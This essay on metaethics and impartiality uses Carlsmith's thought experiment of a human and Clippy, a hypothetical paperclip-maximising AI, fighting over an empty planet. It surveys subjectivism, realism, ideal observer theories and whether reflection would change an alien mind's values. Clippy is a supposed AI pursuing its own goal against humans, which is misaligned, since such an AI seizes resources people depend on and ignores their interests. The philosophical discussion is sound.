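# Impartiality and moral realism in conflicts between agents with different values

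## The question: two agents and one empty planet

Impartiality, in ethics, means judging a matter without favouring any of the parties to it. Philosophers have mostly studied it as a relation between persons, where a fair judge gives each person's interests equal weight. It is harder to say what impartiality requires when two parties disagree about what is worth having. Each has its own value system (everything it ultimately wants or holds to be good), and the two systems require incompatible uses of the same resources. Whether an outsider can say that one side should prevail depends partly on what impartiality requires and partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

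The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Clippy is an imagined AI system whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. You care about joy, love, beauty, understanding, and the flourishing of yourself and others. The two of you come across an empty planet. You want to build a flourishing civilisation on it, and Clippy wants to turn it into paperclips. Neither of you will divide the planet, trade for it or compromise in any other way, so you fight.

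Carlsmith then compares this fight to one between Clippy and a machine that maximises staples. Few people would feel inclined to take sides between two machines with conflicting goals. Carlsmith argues that if value ultimately depends on what agents care about, then from an impartial perspective your fight with Clippy is no different, because you differ from the staple maximiser only in what you care about.

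### What the stipulations remove

Ordinary quarrels offer an outsider several ways to take a side without ruling on anyone's ultimate ends, and Carlsmith's stipulations close them off.

One way is to show that a party has misunderstood its own good. The philosopher Peter Railton imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels terrible because he is dehydrated and does not know it. A fully informed Lonnie would tell him to drink clear fluids, so an observer can say that Lonnie is going wrong by appealing only to his own wish to feel better. No such argument works on the planet, because both sides' values are already idealised. They are the values each agent would have after full reflection and with knowledge of all the non-moral facts. Clippy would still want paperclips after any amount of thought, and you would still care about flourishing, though more coherently than you do now.

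The word "non-moral" matters because it keeps the definition from settling the dispute in advance. If there are moral facts, and full information included them, an ideally informed Clippy might learn that paperclips are worthless and change its mind.

The case assumes that you have a settled set of values, which is a large assumption to make about a human being. A machine's goal might be found in one identifiable part of its design, but a human's cares are tangled together, and different ways of informing and refining them might lead the same person to quite different ends. The case also assumes that Clippy has a psychology rich enough for words like "cares" and "values" to apply. Otherwise an observer could treat Clippy as a hazard, like a flood, without worrying about being fair to it.

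Because the planet is empty, there are no inhabitants to evict and no earlier settler whose claim one of you would override. Carlsmith elsewhere describes a group of men who beat up a homeless man for fun, and an onlooker there has a victim to defend. On the planet, Clippy has not yet done anything to anyone, so any complaint against Clippy has to be about what Clippy wants. There is still an asymmetry, since if you win, people will live there who would otherwise never exist. But it is disputed whether never existing is a loss to anyone, and an observer who thinks it is relies on a consideration that Clippy does not value.

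The remaining consideration is how each side conducts itself in the dispute. If Clippy had offered you half the planet and you had refused, an observer could call you the unreasonable one without having any opinion about paperclips. Carlsmith flags as important that both sides equally refuse to cooperate. This is also the most artificial part of the case, because a planet is easy to divide and both sides might well do better by splitting it than by fighting over it. An impartial observer may want to tell them both so, but that advice does not settle who should have the planet if neither will listen.

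### What different theories of value imply

Subjectivism here means any view on which value ultimately depends on some agent's attitudes, usually idealised ones. On such a view, the civilisation is valuable relative to you, the paperclips are valuable relative to Clippy, and no further fact ranks the two. Many subjectivists also accept the symmetry claim that nothing favours either side once every agent's own values are set aside.

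A view is subjectivist if it explains goodness in terms of attitudes. For the subjectivist, the civilisation is good (relative to you) because your idealised self would want it. An opponent can agree that an ideally wise person would want it, but add that the wise person wants it because it is good. A view that appeals to idealised attitudes is still subjectivist. The philosopher Terence Cuneo counts a fact as stance-independent roughly when a full account of it mentions no attitudes, "whether actual or counterfactual", and the attitudes you would have after perfect reflection are counterfactual. Many philosophers use "subjectivism" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* reserves it for the thesis that a moral judgement reports the speaker's own attitudes, so that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing".

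Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist can therefore say that one use of the planet really is better, whatever you and Clippy think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, though it notes that some accounts add independence from human thought. That independence matters to the dispute over the planet. A diamond consists of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but it is worth a thousand dollars only because people value it at that. If "the civilisation is good" is true in the way the price is, it is true only because someone values the civilisation, and Clippy can reply that someone values its use of the planet too.

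Realists disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), naturalists think moral facts are natural facts, usually understood as the kind we can learn about through scientific methods. The standard example is the theory that goodness is simply pleasure. If that theory were right, an observer could compare the two futures for the planet by estimating how much pleasure each would contain, and a happy civilisation would be better than a heap of paperclips.

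Non-naturalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* describes them, hold that moral properties exist and do not reduce to natural ones. On this view, one side can be right about the planet, but facts about what the planet contains or what is in the two agents' minds would not by themselves amount to that side's being right. David Enoch's robust realism, which holds that moral truths are objective, is one version. Enoch argues in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* that people find it almost irresistible to think of morality as objective once they start to reflect on their own moral practice, though he allows that further argument may force them to revise that thought.

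Expressivists think that moral judgements express practical attitudes and do not describe moral facts. A. J. Ayer defended an early, blunt relative of this view in 1936, when he argued that saying stealing money is wrong is more or less saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. For an expressivist, when you say that the planet ought to go to the civilisation, you express a commitment, and if Clippy says the opposite, it expresses a different one. You can still say wholeheartedly that the civilisation is better, because saying so is how you take a stand.

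### Where the labels overlap

Carlsmith uses "subjectivist" more broadly than most philosophers would, and expects it to include various kinds of naturalist realism. Two examples show how it can include them even though realists define moral facts as independent of anyone's attitudes.

Railton is a naturalist realist who identifies what is good for an agent with what a fully informed version of that agent would want for it. Railton calls this kind of goodness "objective, though relational". For example, the need of Lonnie, the traveller mentioned above, for fluids is an objective fact, but one about Lonnie in particular. By the same test, more paperclips would seem to be good for Clippy. Railton denies, though, that the informed version's advice makes anything good; it only identifies an interest the agent already has. Railton also adds a moral standard that takes every agent's interests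 equally into account, so there could be a fact about which use of the planet meets that standard. But in Railton's theory, reasons to act come from self-interest, so an agent that does not care about the moral standard may have no reason to follow it, and Clippy could accept the whole theory without changing what it does.

The other example comes from the Cornell realists, a group of naturalists who think goodness is like health, a complicated natural property that is hard to observe directly but has characteristic causes and effects. They hold that the word "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in 1991 with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use moral words as we do, to praise, blame and guide action, but a different property regulates their usage. The Cornell theory implies that their word "right"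 means something different from ours, so we are not disagreeing with them about what is right, though most people think we plainly are.

Suppose that a whole society of Clippies talks this way, with facts about paperclips regulating its use of "good". You say that the civilisation would be good, they say that the paperclips would be, and both statements are true because each is about a different, real property. These properties need not depend on anyone's attitudes, so this is not subjectivism, but the result for the planet is much the same. A naturalist who identifies goodness with pleasure for every speaker avoids this result. Defenders of the Cornell view also dispute the objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several recent replies to it.

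### How many philosophers are realists

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* by Bourget and Chalmers, the latest of its kind, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, about 23% of those invited. Of the 1,719 who answered the question about moral realism, 62% favored realism and 26% favored anti-realism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. A more detailed question, with 1,024 answers, offered five positions. Respondents could endorse more than one, so the table gives two figures for each position.

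| Position | Accept or lean toward | Endorse this one only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Error theory | 5.3% | 3.9% |

Constructivists accept that there are moral truths but think they depend on the attitudes or reasoning of agents, so they count as subjectivists in the sense used here. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false. In their view, if you or Clippy claimed to be morally in the right, that claim would be false.

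The 62% figure is a poor guide to how many philosophers would say you are right about the planet. If Carlsmith is correct that some naturalist realism belongs with subjectivism, then only the non-naturalists, about a quarter of respondents, clearly belong on the other side. Naturalists would divide according to whether the natural facts they appeal to are the same for every speaker or vary by community. The survey also had no question about agents like Clippy. The numbers do show that neither camp is fringe, so an answer to the planet case that simply assumes one of them will fail to persuade many informed people.

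### Being right, being favoured, insisting

Three questions about the planet are easy to confuse. Is one side right, meaning that its use of the planet really is better? May an observer who belongs to neither side favour it? And may that side refuse every compromise?

The theories above bear most directly on whether one side is right. Many realists can say yes, but a subjectivist will ask whose values we are using to judge.

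An observer might favour a side even if neither is right in the realist's sense. A human traveller who comes upon the fight will probably hope that the civilisation wins, and if subjectivism is true, she makes no mistake in helping it. She is acting on her own values, though, and may no longer count as impartial. Conversely, a mediator whom both sides accepted on condition that he stay neutral may be quite sure that one of them is right and still have good reason not to act on that belief. An observer may also have good reason not to take a side if he is convinced that there is a right answer but cannot tell what it is.

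Being right about which outcome is better does not by itself show that you may insist on it. Suppose a woman decides to cover her garden with gravel, and her neighbour correctly thinks that vegetables would be a far better use of the ground. The owner may still insist on gravel, and the neighbour may not overrule her, because the garden is hers. Nobody owns the empty planet, so if you refuse to give way to Clippy, you will have to appeal to the worth of what you want to build, find some other ground for your claim, or rely on force. Even a realist who is certain that the civilisation is better still has to explain how that would give you the moral authority to demand that Clippy stop.

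## What makes an observer impartial

Whether an outsider can favour one side of the fight over the planet and still be impartial depends on what he is supposed to be impartial between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), calling someone "impartial" is incomplete without specifying a group and a respect. On the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, an agent is impartial with regard to a group in some respect if, in that respect, her actions are not influenced by which members gain or lose. The entry's example is a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial among the candidates when she judges them on merit, and also impartial among her children in the care she gives them, even though she ignores merit there and puts them ahead of other people's children.

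Gert's definition does not make impartiality a good thing. A serial killer who picks his victims by their resemblance to a celebrity may be impartial with respect to their religion. If a father promises an heirloom to one of his two sons and then tosses a coin to decide who gets it, he follows an impartial procedure but breaks his promise.

An observer of the planet might be impartial between you and Clippy as parties, among the interests of everyone affected, or between flourishing and paperclips as ends. Someone can be impartial in one of these ways but not in another. Philosophers have described several observers who could be called impartial, and these observers judge the planet differently.

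### An observer with no values

A blank observer knows every non-moral fact about the planet but has no values. He cannot favour the civilisation or the paperclips, because nothing matters to him. He seems purely impartial, which might suggest that an impartial observer would call your fight with Clippy a tie.

But calling two outcomes equally good is also a judgment. It requires some measure on which they score the same, and the blank observer has none. He has no reason either to want you to split the planet, toss a coin for it or stop shooting. If one side started torturing prisoners, he would notice but have no objection.

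In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe considers a dilemma for anyone who wants an impartial standpoint but does not believe in mind-independent moral facts. Such a person can judge by local standards and inherit their biases, or step back from all standards and have no basis for judging. The blank observer has stepped back from all standards, so he gives you no reason to beat Clippy or to treat Clippy as an equal.

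### Equal concern for everyone's welfare

Most philosophers who appeal to an impartial point of view imagine a sympathetic observer. David Hume noticed in 1751 that people change their language when they make moral judgements. A man who calls someone his enemy speaks from his own situation, and his hearers need not share the feeling. When he calls the same person vicious or depraved, he expects them to agree, so he must speak from a point of view he shares with them.

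Hume's common point of view is a fairly weak requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an elitist who thinks the powerful have special rights may also expect every correct judge to agree. The requirement is also tied to what humans share, since Hume's speaker must "touch a string" to which all mankind responds, and Clippy may have no such string.

Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that to weigh my interests against yours, I must look at both through the eyes of a third person who has no particular connection with either of us. Ben-Moshe reconstructs how people come to imagine this impartial spectator. We find others judging us, realise that some of them are ill-informed or have a stake in the matter, and picture a bystander who is well informed and has no stake. At first this bystander may still share the prejudices of his society. Ben-Moshe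 uses the example of John Newton, an eighteenth-century captain of slave ships, to show how a person can overcome them. Newton spent years among Africans, learned to see the slave trade from the captives' side and became an abolitionist.

Smith's spectator can sympathise with someone by imagining himself in their situation, or by imagining being that person in it. If you picture yourself on a planet covered in paperclips, you will probably feel bored or horrified. To treat Clippy fairly, you would have to imagine being Clippy there, and it is unclear whether Clippy would have any experiences to imagine.

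The simplest observer in this tradition, here called the benevolent observer, gives a benefit the same weight whoever receives it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from "the point of view" of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. Smith's spectator differs slightly, since Ben-Moshe denies that the spectator adds everyone's interests into one total. The benevolent observer will favour whichever plan for the planet would produce more welfare, so she has to find out how much welfare Clippy has at stake.

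Clippy may have no welfare. If welfare consists in pleasant experience, and Clippy is a factory that runs clever software and feels nothing, then paperclips do Clippy no good. If welfare consists in getting what you want, Clippy seems to have a great deal at stake. But Greaves and Lederman describe a standard objection to the simplest form of this theory, which is that some of a person's preferences, such as those that lead her to give to charity, are for things that do not intuitively make her own life better. Clippy's preferences might all be like that. It wants paperclips to exist whether or not it survives to see them, and it may want nothing for itself.

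The benevolent observer also has to decide whose welfare to count. If she counts the people who would one day live on the planet, perhaps billions of good lives count in your favour. If she counts only individuals who already exist, she is comparing your satisfaction with Clippy's. If Clippy is conscious after all, and takes more delight in a single paperclip than a human being feels in a lifetime, she might have to award it the planet, and she could not object that paperclips aren't worth delighting in.

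So she does not side with humans automatically. She is impartial between persons but not between value systems, because she compares the two futures by how individuals fare, which you care about and Clippy does not. If Clippy lost, it could not accuse her of giving its interests less weight than yours, but it could point out that she used a measure only you value.

### The archangel and the fanatic

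An observer might try to avoid this complaint by letting the parties supply the measure. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a theory of this kind, universal prescriptivism. It holds that a moral judgement is a prescription that the speaker must be willing to apply to every case with the same general features, including those in which he would be the person affected.

In one of Hare's examples, a motorist wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. If the motorist thinks he ought to move it, he must also accept that someone should move it in the imaginary case where he is the cyclist and has the cyclist's preferences. Hare argued that if the motorist fully grasps how much the cyclist minds, he will acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen to him in that case. Since both preferences are now his own, he can settle the conflict as he would any other among his desires,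 by following the stronger one. When he extends this reasoning to everyone an action affects, he arrives at preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences, taken together, as far as possible. People reason this way badly, so Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses who does it perfectly.

Hare's most troublesome case was the fanatic. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined a Nazi so devoted to exterminating Jews that he would want the Nazis to kill him too if he discovered that he was Jewish. Putting himself in his victims' place does not change this man's mind, though it would change an ordinary selfish person's. Hare conceded at the time that argument could not defeat such fanatics, and took comfort in how rare they are. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he gave a better reply. The Nazi's ideal is one preference, to be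 weighed by strength against the preferences of all the people he wants to kill. They will outweigh the preference of any fanatic we are likely to meet. If a fanatic's preference were strong enough to outweigh all the others, the archangel would have to side with him, but Hare doubted that any human being has one that strong.

Hare's reassurance depends on facts about human beings, but Clippy is not human and would willingly be melted down for paperclips. The empty planet also has no large group of victims whose preferences could outweigh Clippy's, so the archangel has to compare Clippy's preference directly with yours. She needs a common scale for the strength of your desire for a civilisation and Clippy's desire for paperclips. The choices you and Clippy make can't provide one. Each of you might give up everything you have for the planet, but that only shows how each of you ranks it against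 your own other options. The economist John Harsanyi's observer, who chooses as if he had an equal chance of being any of the parties, also needs a common scale.

Carlsmith sees why preference utilitarianism attracts a subjectivist who wants to help others without imposing his will on them, but he rejects it, partly because it is hard to say whose preferences count. Agents can have preferences about worlds in which they do not exist. Suppose you could either build Clippy or use the same materials to make more paperclips than Clippy ever would. Clippy would prefer the second option. If merely possible agents count, then, the archangel may have to satisfy infinitely many agents that will never exist, with every possible set of wants. In the case of the empty planet, much of the support for a civilisation would come from its future inhabitants, who are merely possible people if Clippy wins.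 An archangel who counts them needs a reason to leave out all the possible Clippies.

The view still fails if it counts only actual agents. Carlsmith imagines that you could save lives and prevent suffering, but then learn that a huge number of paperclip maximisers live in distant star systems. They will never meet you or find out what you did. If there are enough of them, the archangel will tell you to build paperclip factories instead. Carlsmith also imagines a machine that produces one AI system after another, each with a random goal, while a preference utilitarian tries to accommodate each new goal.

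Suppose a vast number of sadists, scattered across the universe, all want someone to suffer in a certain patch of desert that none of them will ever see. If there are enough of them, their combined preferences outweigh the victim's. The archangel could refuse to count sadistic preferences, but she took on everyone's preferences to avoid judging what other agents should want.

A committed preference utilitarian could accept these conclusions, or could reply, as Hare did to similar cases, that our intuitions developed for ordinary life and are a poor guide to fantastic examples. That reply is weaker here, because a dispute between a human and a paperclip maximiser over an empty planet is already a fantastic example. The cases show that the archangel has made a strong commitment, though not that she is biased towards any agent. She holds that satisfying preferences is what matters, whatever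 the preferences are for. You don't believe that, and neither does Clippy, who would see no point in a universe full of contented staple maximisers.

### Neutral between ends

A mediator who is impartial between value systems does not favour either side because of what it values, so he does not consider which future holds more welfare or satisfies the stronger preferences. He can still favour a side on other grounds. If Clippy had promised to stay away from the planet, the mediator could rule for you, provided that he would still do so if you wanted the paperclips and Clippy wanted the civilisation. Carlsmith's stipulations rule out such grounds in the case of the empty planet.

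Unlike the blank observer, the mediator can recommend a fair procedure. He can urge you both to divide the planet and, if you will not, to toss a coin for it. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that a lifeguard who can save either one drowning swimmer or five others should toss a coin, because this gives each of the six the same chance. Many philosophers find that hard to accept when the numbers are so unequal. A mediator who has one party on each side and does not rank their ends has less reason to object to a coin toss. Under David Enoch's principle of Impartiality, people whose conflict is only one of preferences should likewise look for an even-handed solution.

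To recommend a coin toss, the mediator has to value even-handedness, and value systems differ on that too. Clippy cares about fair procedures only as a means to paperclips. A zealot who regards any compromise with Clippy as a betrayal will think that the mediator has taken the wrong side. Neutrality can also lead the mediator to propose terrible compromises. If Clippy wanted to fill the planet with creatures in constant pain and you wanted to prevent it, a mediator who stayed neutral about the content of both aims would still propose that you take half each. Anyone who finds that monstrous believes that an observer should sometimes take account of what the parties want.

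### A judge with a standard

People don't ordinarily think a judge is partial merely because one party wins. Hooker's *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* makes a related criticism of Gert's definition. Many rules require the person applying them to consider who benefits. For example, a company that rewards productivity must give some workers more than others. Hooker proposes that someone applies a rule impartially when she is guided solely by the distinctions that the rule makes relevant. Suppose a manager who has to reward people for their contributions ranks strength above planning because he likes strong people more than clever ones. His reading of "contribution" may be reasonable, but he is not applying the rule impartially.

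William Godwin gave an extreme example of such a judge in 1793. A fire threatens both Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings will benefit thousands, and a chambermaid, and only one can be saved. Godwin would save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were his own mother. He asked what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" to change the answer. Many readers recoil from this conclusion, but they cannot fairly accuse Godwin of favouritism, because he applies one standard, the general good, to everybody.

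Suppose there is a correct standard for ranking uses of the planet, and it places a civilisation above a heap of paperclips. A judge who applies this standard can rule for you without being partial to you. If you and Clippy swapped goals, so that Clippy wanted the civilisation, she would rule for Clippy. If the mediator ruled for you because Clippy had broken a promise, however, he would still rule for you after the swap.

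The judge's case depends on the standard being correct, and her fairness in applying it does not show that it is. A judge from a society of Clippies could apply the rule "the more paperclips, the better" with perfect consistency and without favouring her friends. Hooker describes a man named Stephan who applies a code of rules to everyone impartially, even though he campaigned for the code because it would benefit his own group. If there is no correct standard, the judge who rules for you may be in much the same position as the Clippy judge. Much of the disagreement between realists and subjectivists is about whether there is one.

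### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth tried to describe an observer whose reactions would determine what is right, so that nobody would need to supply him with a moral standard first. In a paper published in 1952, Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, lists the traits that Firth gave this observer:

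- **Omniscient:** he knows all the non-ethical facts.
- **Omnipercipient:** he can imagine those facts vividly and all together, including what it is like to be each person involved.
- **Disinterested:** he has no interest in any particular person or thing.
- **Dispassionate:** he feels no emotions.
- **Consistent:** he reacts in the same way to relevantly similar cases.
- **Otherwise human:** in all other respects he is a normal person.

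Firth deliberately left out love and compassion because he thought they help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that come with them, which he had already listed. Critics have doubted that anyone should trust the moral judgement of a person with no emotions or attachments, let alone define morality by it.

Firth's requirement of disinterestedness excludes only attachments to particular people or things, such as a wish that your own family should have the planet. It doesn't exclude Clippy's goal, which is general. Clippy wants paperclips, no matter who makes them or where they are. An omniscient, vividly imaginative, consistent and unemotional Clippy would therefore satisfy every condition on the list except the last. So if the ideal observer favours the civilisation, it is probably because he is human.

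### If ideal observers disagree

Richard Brandt proposed an analysis that allows ideal observers to react differently. According to Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Brandt suggested in *Hopi Ethics* that when I say an act would be wrong, I mean that I would feel obligated not to do it if I were normal, impartial and fully informed. Harman imagines two people arguing about abortion. Under those conditions, one would feel obligated not to have an abortion and the other would not. Brandt's analysis implies that both are telling the truth about themselves and do not really disagree, though they certainly seem to. Harman credits this line of objection to Charles Stevenson and notes that Brandt later abandoned the analysis. In the planet case, the analysis implies that you and Clippy would each be correctly describing your own idealised reactions.

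Firth's theory avoids that result because both speakers are talking about how every ideal observer would react. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on this point, arguing that it can explain genuine ethical disagreement. But if some ideal observers would approve of the civilisation and others would not, it is false that every ideal observer would approve of it. So if idealised Clippies qualify as ideal observers, your claim that the civilisation is better is false, and so is Clippy's claim about the paperclips.

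Thomas Carson took the middle position that moral questions have correct answers when ideal observers agree about them, and perhaps not otherwise. Ben-Moshe defends a similar view on Smith's behalf, in which the impartial spectator rules out slavery and genocide everywhere but leaves standards of politeness to each society. Ben-Moshe starts from the very modest assumption that even a slaveholder thinks he should be impartial when he weighs the claims of other slaveholders. Better information and sympathy can then extend that impartiality to the people he enslaves. This is a plausible account of how humans might come to agree, but Clippy may never have weighed anyone's claims impartially, and so may have no impartiality to extend.

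Others would make the ideal observers agree by giving them more traits in common. Campbell requires an impartial concern for the welfare of conscious creatures, and Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, considers an observer who is omniscient and virtuous. Kawall's proposal would be circular if a virtuous observer were simply one who makes correct moral judgements, because we could not then use her judgements to explain what correctness is. Kawall accepts that the proposal needs an independent account of the virtues. Campbell avoids this circularity by defining benevolence in terms of welfare. But Campbell's observer is very close to the benevolent observer described earlier, and Clippy can ask why the observer should care about welfare and not about paperclips. Campbell defends a theory of this kind as a proposal for how we should use our moral concepts,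 given what we want from a moral theory. That may be a good reason for us to adopt it, but Clippy does not want the same things from a moral theory.

Kawall also argues that we can often predict an ideal observer's reaction without being ideal ourselves, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. When two people give different predictions, one of them may have made a mistake, so their disagreement is not evidence that ideal observers would disagree. Two humans who disagree about what to do with the planet might therefore be disagreeing about a question with a single answer. Clippy is a harder case, because Carlsmith stipulates that its values would still differ from yours after full information and reflection.

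### Which observers can take a side

| Observer | Who gets the planet? | What the observer must bring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank observer | No verdict, and no preference for peace or a fair split | Nothing |
| Benevolent observer | The side whose plan contains more welfare, probably yours | The view that welfare matters, and a view about whose welfare counts |
| Archangel | The side with the stronger total preferences | An exchange rate between preferences, and a view about whose preferences count |
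| Mediator | Neither; a fair split or a coin toss | A commitment to even-handedness |
| Judge | Whichever side the correct standard favours | A correct standard |
| Firth's ideal observer | Probably you, if all ideal observers are human | Human reactions |

An observer can favour you and still be impartial in a recognised sense, but taking a side always requires some commitment beyond impartiality, and Clippy can object to that commitment. It can tell the benevolent observer that she measures both futures by something it does not value, and she may have to agree. The judge can reply more forcefully that if her standard is correct, Clippy's rejection of it does not matter, just as a losing party's dislike of the law does not affect a court's verdict.

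## Subjectivism and the argument from symmetry

A subjectivist will say that the judge has no such standard to apply. If value depends on what agents care about, every standard for ranking uses of the planet belongs to somebody, and the judge who rules for you has borrowed yours. Carlsmith's comparison between your fight with Clippy and a fight between two machines relies on reasoning of this kind, which runs roughly as follows:

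1. What is valuable depends in the end on agents' idealised values.
2. Your idealised values favour the civilisation, Clippy's favour the paperclips, and no further reflection would change either.
3. An observer who takes an impartial view sets aside your values, Clippy's values and his own.
4. So nothing in that view marks either side as correct.

The conclusion is the symmetry claim. The argument has a small gap, because the universe may contain other agents, and an observer who has set aside only three value systems could still ask what they want. But he would need a reason to let a majority of onlookers decide, and for a subjectivist that reason would also have to come from somebody's values. It is simplest to suppose that he sets aside every agent's values.

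If attitudes are the only source of value, someone who ignores all attitudes will find nothing that favours either side. A realist would expect him to find something, because realists think that the civilisation's worth never came from anyone's attitudes. For a subjectivist, though, the conclusion adds very little to the first premise.

### What people infer from it

People usually go on to say that the observer must not favour either side, that you and Clippy ought to compromise, or that your values are arbitrary. Each of these claims needs a further normative premise, and an observer who has set aside everyone's values cannot supply one.

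The argument that the observer must stay neutral usually rests on two premises, that we should treat like cases alike and that he has found no difference between the two sides. The second premise is false, because one plan would fill the planet with people who fall in love, argue and make music, and the other would fill it with bent wire. Like the blank observer, he can't say whether any of the differences between these plans matters. He can't rely on the first premise either, because it is a norm that some agents accept and others reject, and he has set all such norms aside.

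The British philosopher Bernard Williams criticised a cruder version of this inference in 1972. Some people assume that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and conclude that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another. Their conclusion uses "wrong" in a non-relative sense, which their premise rules out. An observer makes much the same mistake if he reasons that, because nothing is right from an impartial view, he must not take sides.

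A duty to compromise is no easier to derive. You and Clippy could split the planet, toss a coin for it, fight to the death over it or blow it up, and each option treats you both alike. To prefer the split, someone has to think that peace is better than war, or that both parties getting something is better than one getting nothing.

The charge of arbitrariness is vaguer. We usually call a decision arbitrary when it needs a justification and has none, as when a teacher fails every third student on the list. The observer will find no justification for your love of joy, but he will also find no rule that requires one. Some people mean instead that your values are an accident, since a different history would have given you different ones. That is true, but it needs another premise to become a criticism. A man who realises that he would have believed in a different god if he had grown up elsewhere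 has some reason to worry, because there is a fact about which gods exist and his upbringing may have led him away from it. According to subjectivists, there is no such fact that your love of joy could fail to match, so the accident ought to worry a realist more than a subjectivist.

Even a fact that favoured one side might not settle what to do. Timothy Williamson holds that claims about what we ought to do often express mind-independent truths, and that we know many of these truths. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) replies that knowing what we in fact ought to do does not settle what to do. Many realists would answer that a person who knows she ought to do something, and still wonders whether to do it, has not fully grasped what she knows. But if Clarke-Doane is right that a fact favouring one side would leave the decision open, then finding that there is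 no such fact does not settle the decision either.

The argument from symmetry persuades many people because they already hold its missing premises. They think, for example, that nobody should impose a way of life on others without being able to show them that it is better. Someone who believes this and accepts the symmetry claim has a reason not to fight Clippy. But her reason comes from her own values, including fairness, which Clippy doesn't share, so the argument would restrain only her.

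### Would reflection change Clippy's mind?

The case depends on the stipulation that Clippy's values survive reflection. In real conflicts, people often hope that the other side's values would not. Carlsmith recalls talking to a subjectivist who explained the wrongness of the Nazis' actions this way. She thought the Nazis really wanted physical and emotional security but pursued it in a very confused way, and would not have endorsed their actions if they had been better informed and more reflective. That may have been true of some of them, but this explanation makes the wrongness of their actions depend on a guess about their psychology. Most people would condemn the Nazis even if the guess were mistaken.

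Philosophers use the example of an ideally coherent Caligula to rule out the hope that coherence and full information would lead everyone to act morally. Allan Gibbard introduced the example, and Sharon Street made it central to the debate about constructivism. Caligula's only aim is to maximise the suffering of others. He knows all the non-moral facts, reasons perfectly, and has no hidden wish for love or safety that reflection might reveal. Anyone who still thinks he acts wrongly must be judging him by a standard other than coherence or factual accuracy.

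Street accepts the uncomfortable result that this Caligula has good reason to torture people, because she thinks an agent's reasons depend on what follows from that agent's own evaluative outlook. (Kantian constructivists disagree, because they think being an agent at all commits him to morality.) Street makes the result easier to accept by pointing out how strange he is. When we recoil from it, we may be picturing the actual emperor, or some other cruel human, who probably had other concerns that his cruelty damaged. We also have every reason to stop the imaginary Caligula, even if he has reason to torture us.

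Caligula is in one respect a better test of subjectivism than Clippy, because he wants his victims to suffer and most people are sure that he is wrong. Clippy is so alien that, as Carlsmith notes, ordinary judgements of right and wrong may not seem to apply to it. A subjectivist has to explain people's certainty about Caligula without claiming that reflection would change his mind.

In his 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made fun of the hope that all clever minds will agree. The Pebblesorters are a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. They cannot say what makes a heap correct, though the reader can work out that it needs a prime number of pebbles. They still make progress. An early leader proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and later generations realised that it was not (91 is 7 times 13).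 Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19 (1,957 is 19 times 103).

The Pebblesorters then set out to build artificial minds. A few cynics, the Heap Relativists, warn that such a mind might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Everyone else finds this absurd. They argue that smarter creatures have always built better heaps, so a superintelligent machine would immediately see which heaps were correct. They think even a machine designed to build heaps of 91 would eventually notice its mistake and switch to 101 or 103.

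The Pebblesorters have good reason to be optimistic about one another because they share a standard, even though none of them has managed to state it. That is why the philosopher's two heaps could end a war. But a machine designed to build heaps of 91 could know that 91 is 7 times 13 and go on building them, because it never cared about primes. Like the Pebblesorters, humans may make moral progress by relying on a standard they already share. When the slave trader John Newton became an abolitionist, he may have been drawing on sympathies he had in common with other people. His change of mind gives us some hope that other humans who do terrible things will change too, but very little hope that Clippy will.

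### Who gets to say "good"?

If your values determine what is good, as subjectivists hold, then taking a pill that made you love paperclips would apparently make paperclips good. One way to avoid this awkward result is to treat "good" as a rigid term, which means that it refers to the same thing whatever situation we are describing. For example, "eight" is rigid because it would still refer to eight if the solar system had nine planets, whereas "the number of planets" would then refer to nine.

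On this proposal, your actual values determine what "good" refers to when you use it, which might be joy, love and beauty. The word still refers to those things even when you describe a situation in which you want something else, so you can correctly say that joy would still be good if you loved paperclips. If Clippy tells you that paperclips are good, you can say that this is false, as you use the word.

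The proposal affects how a subjectivist should state the symmetry claim. Suppose a human observer who shares your values says, "Neither use of the planet is better." He is using "better" in the human way, so on this proposal his claim is false. He would instead have to say that nothing outside the two value systems favours the human use of "better" over Clippy's.

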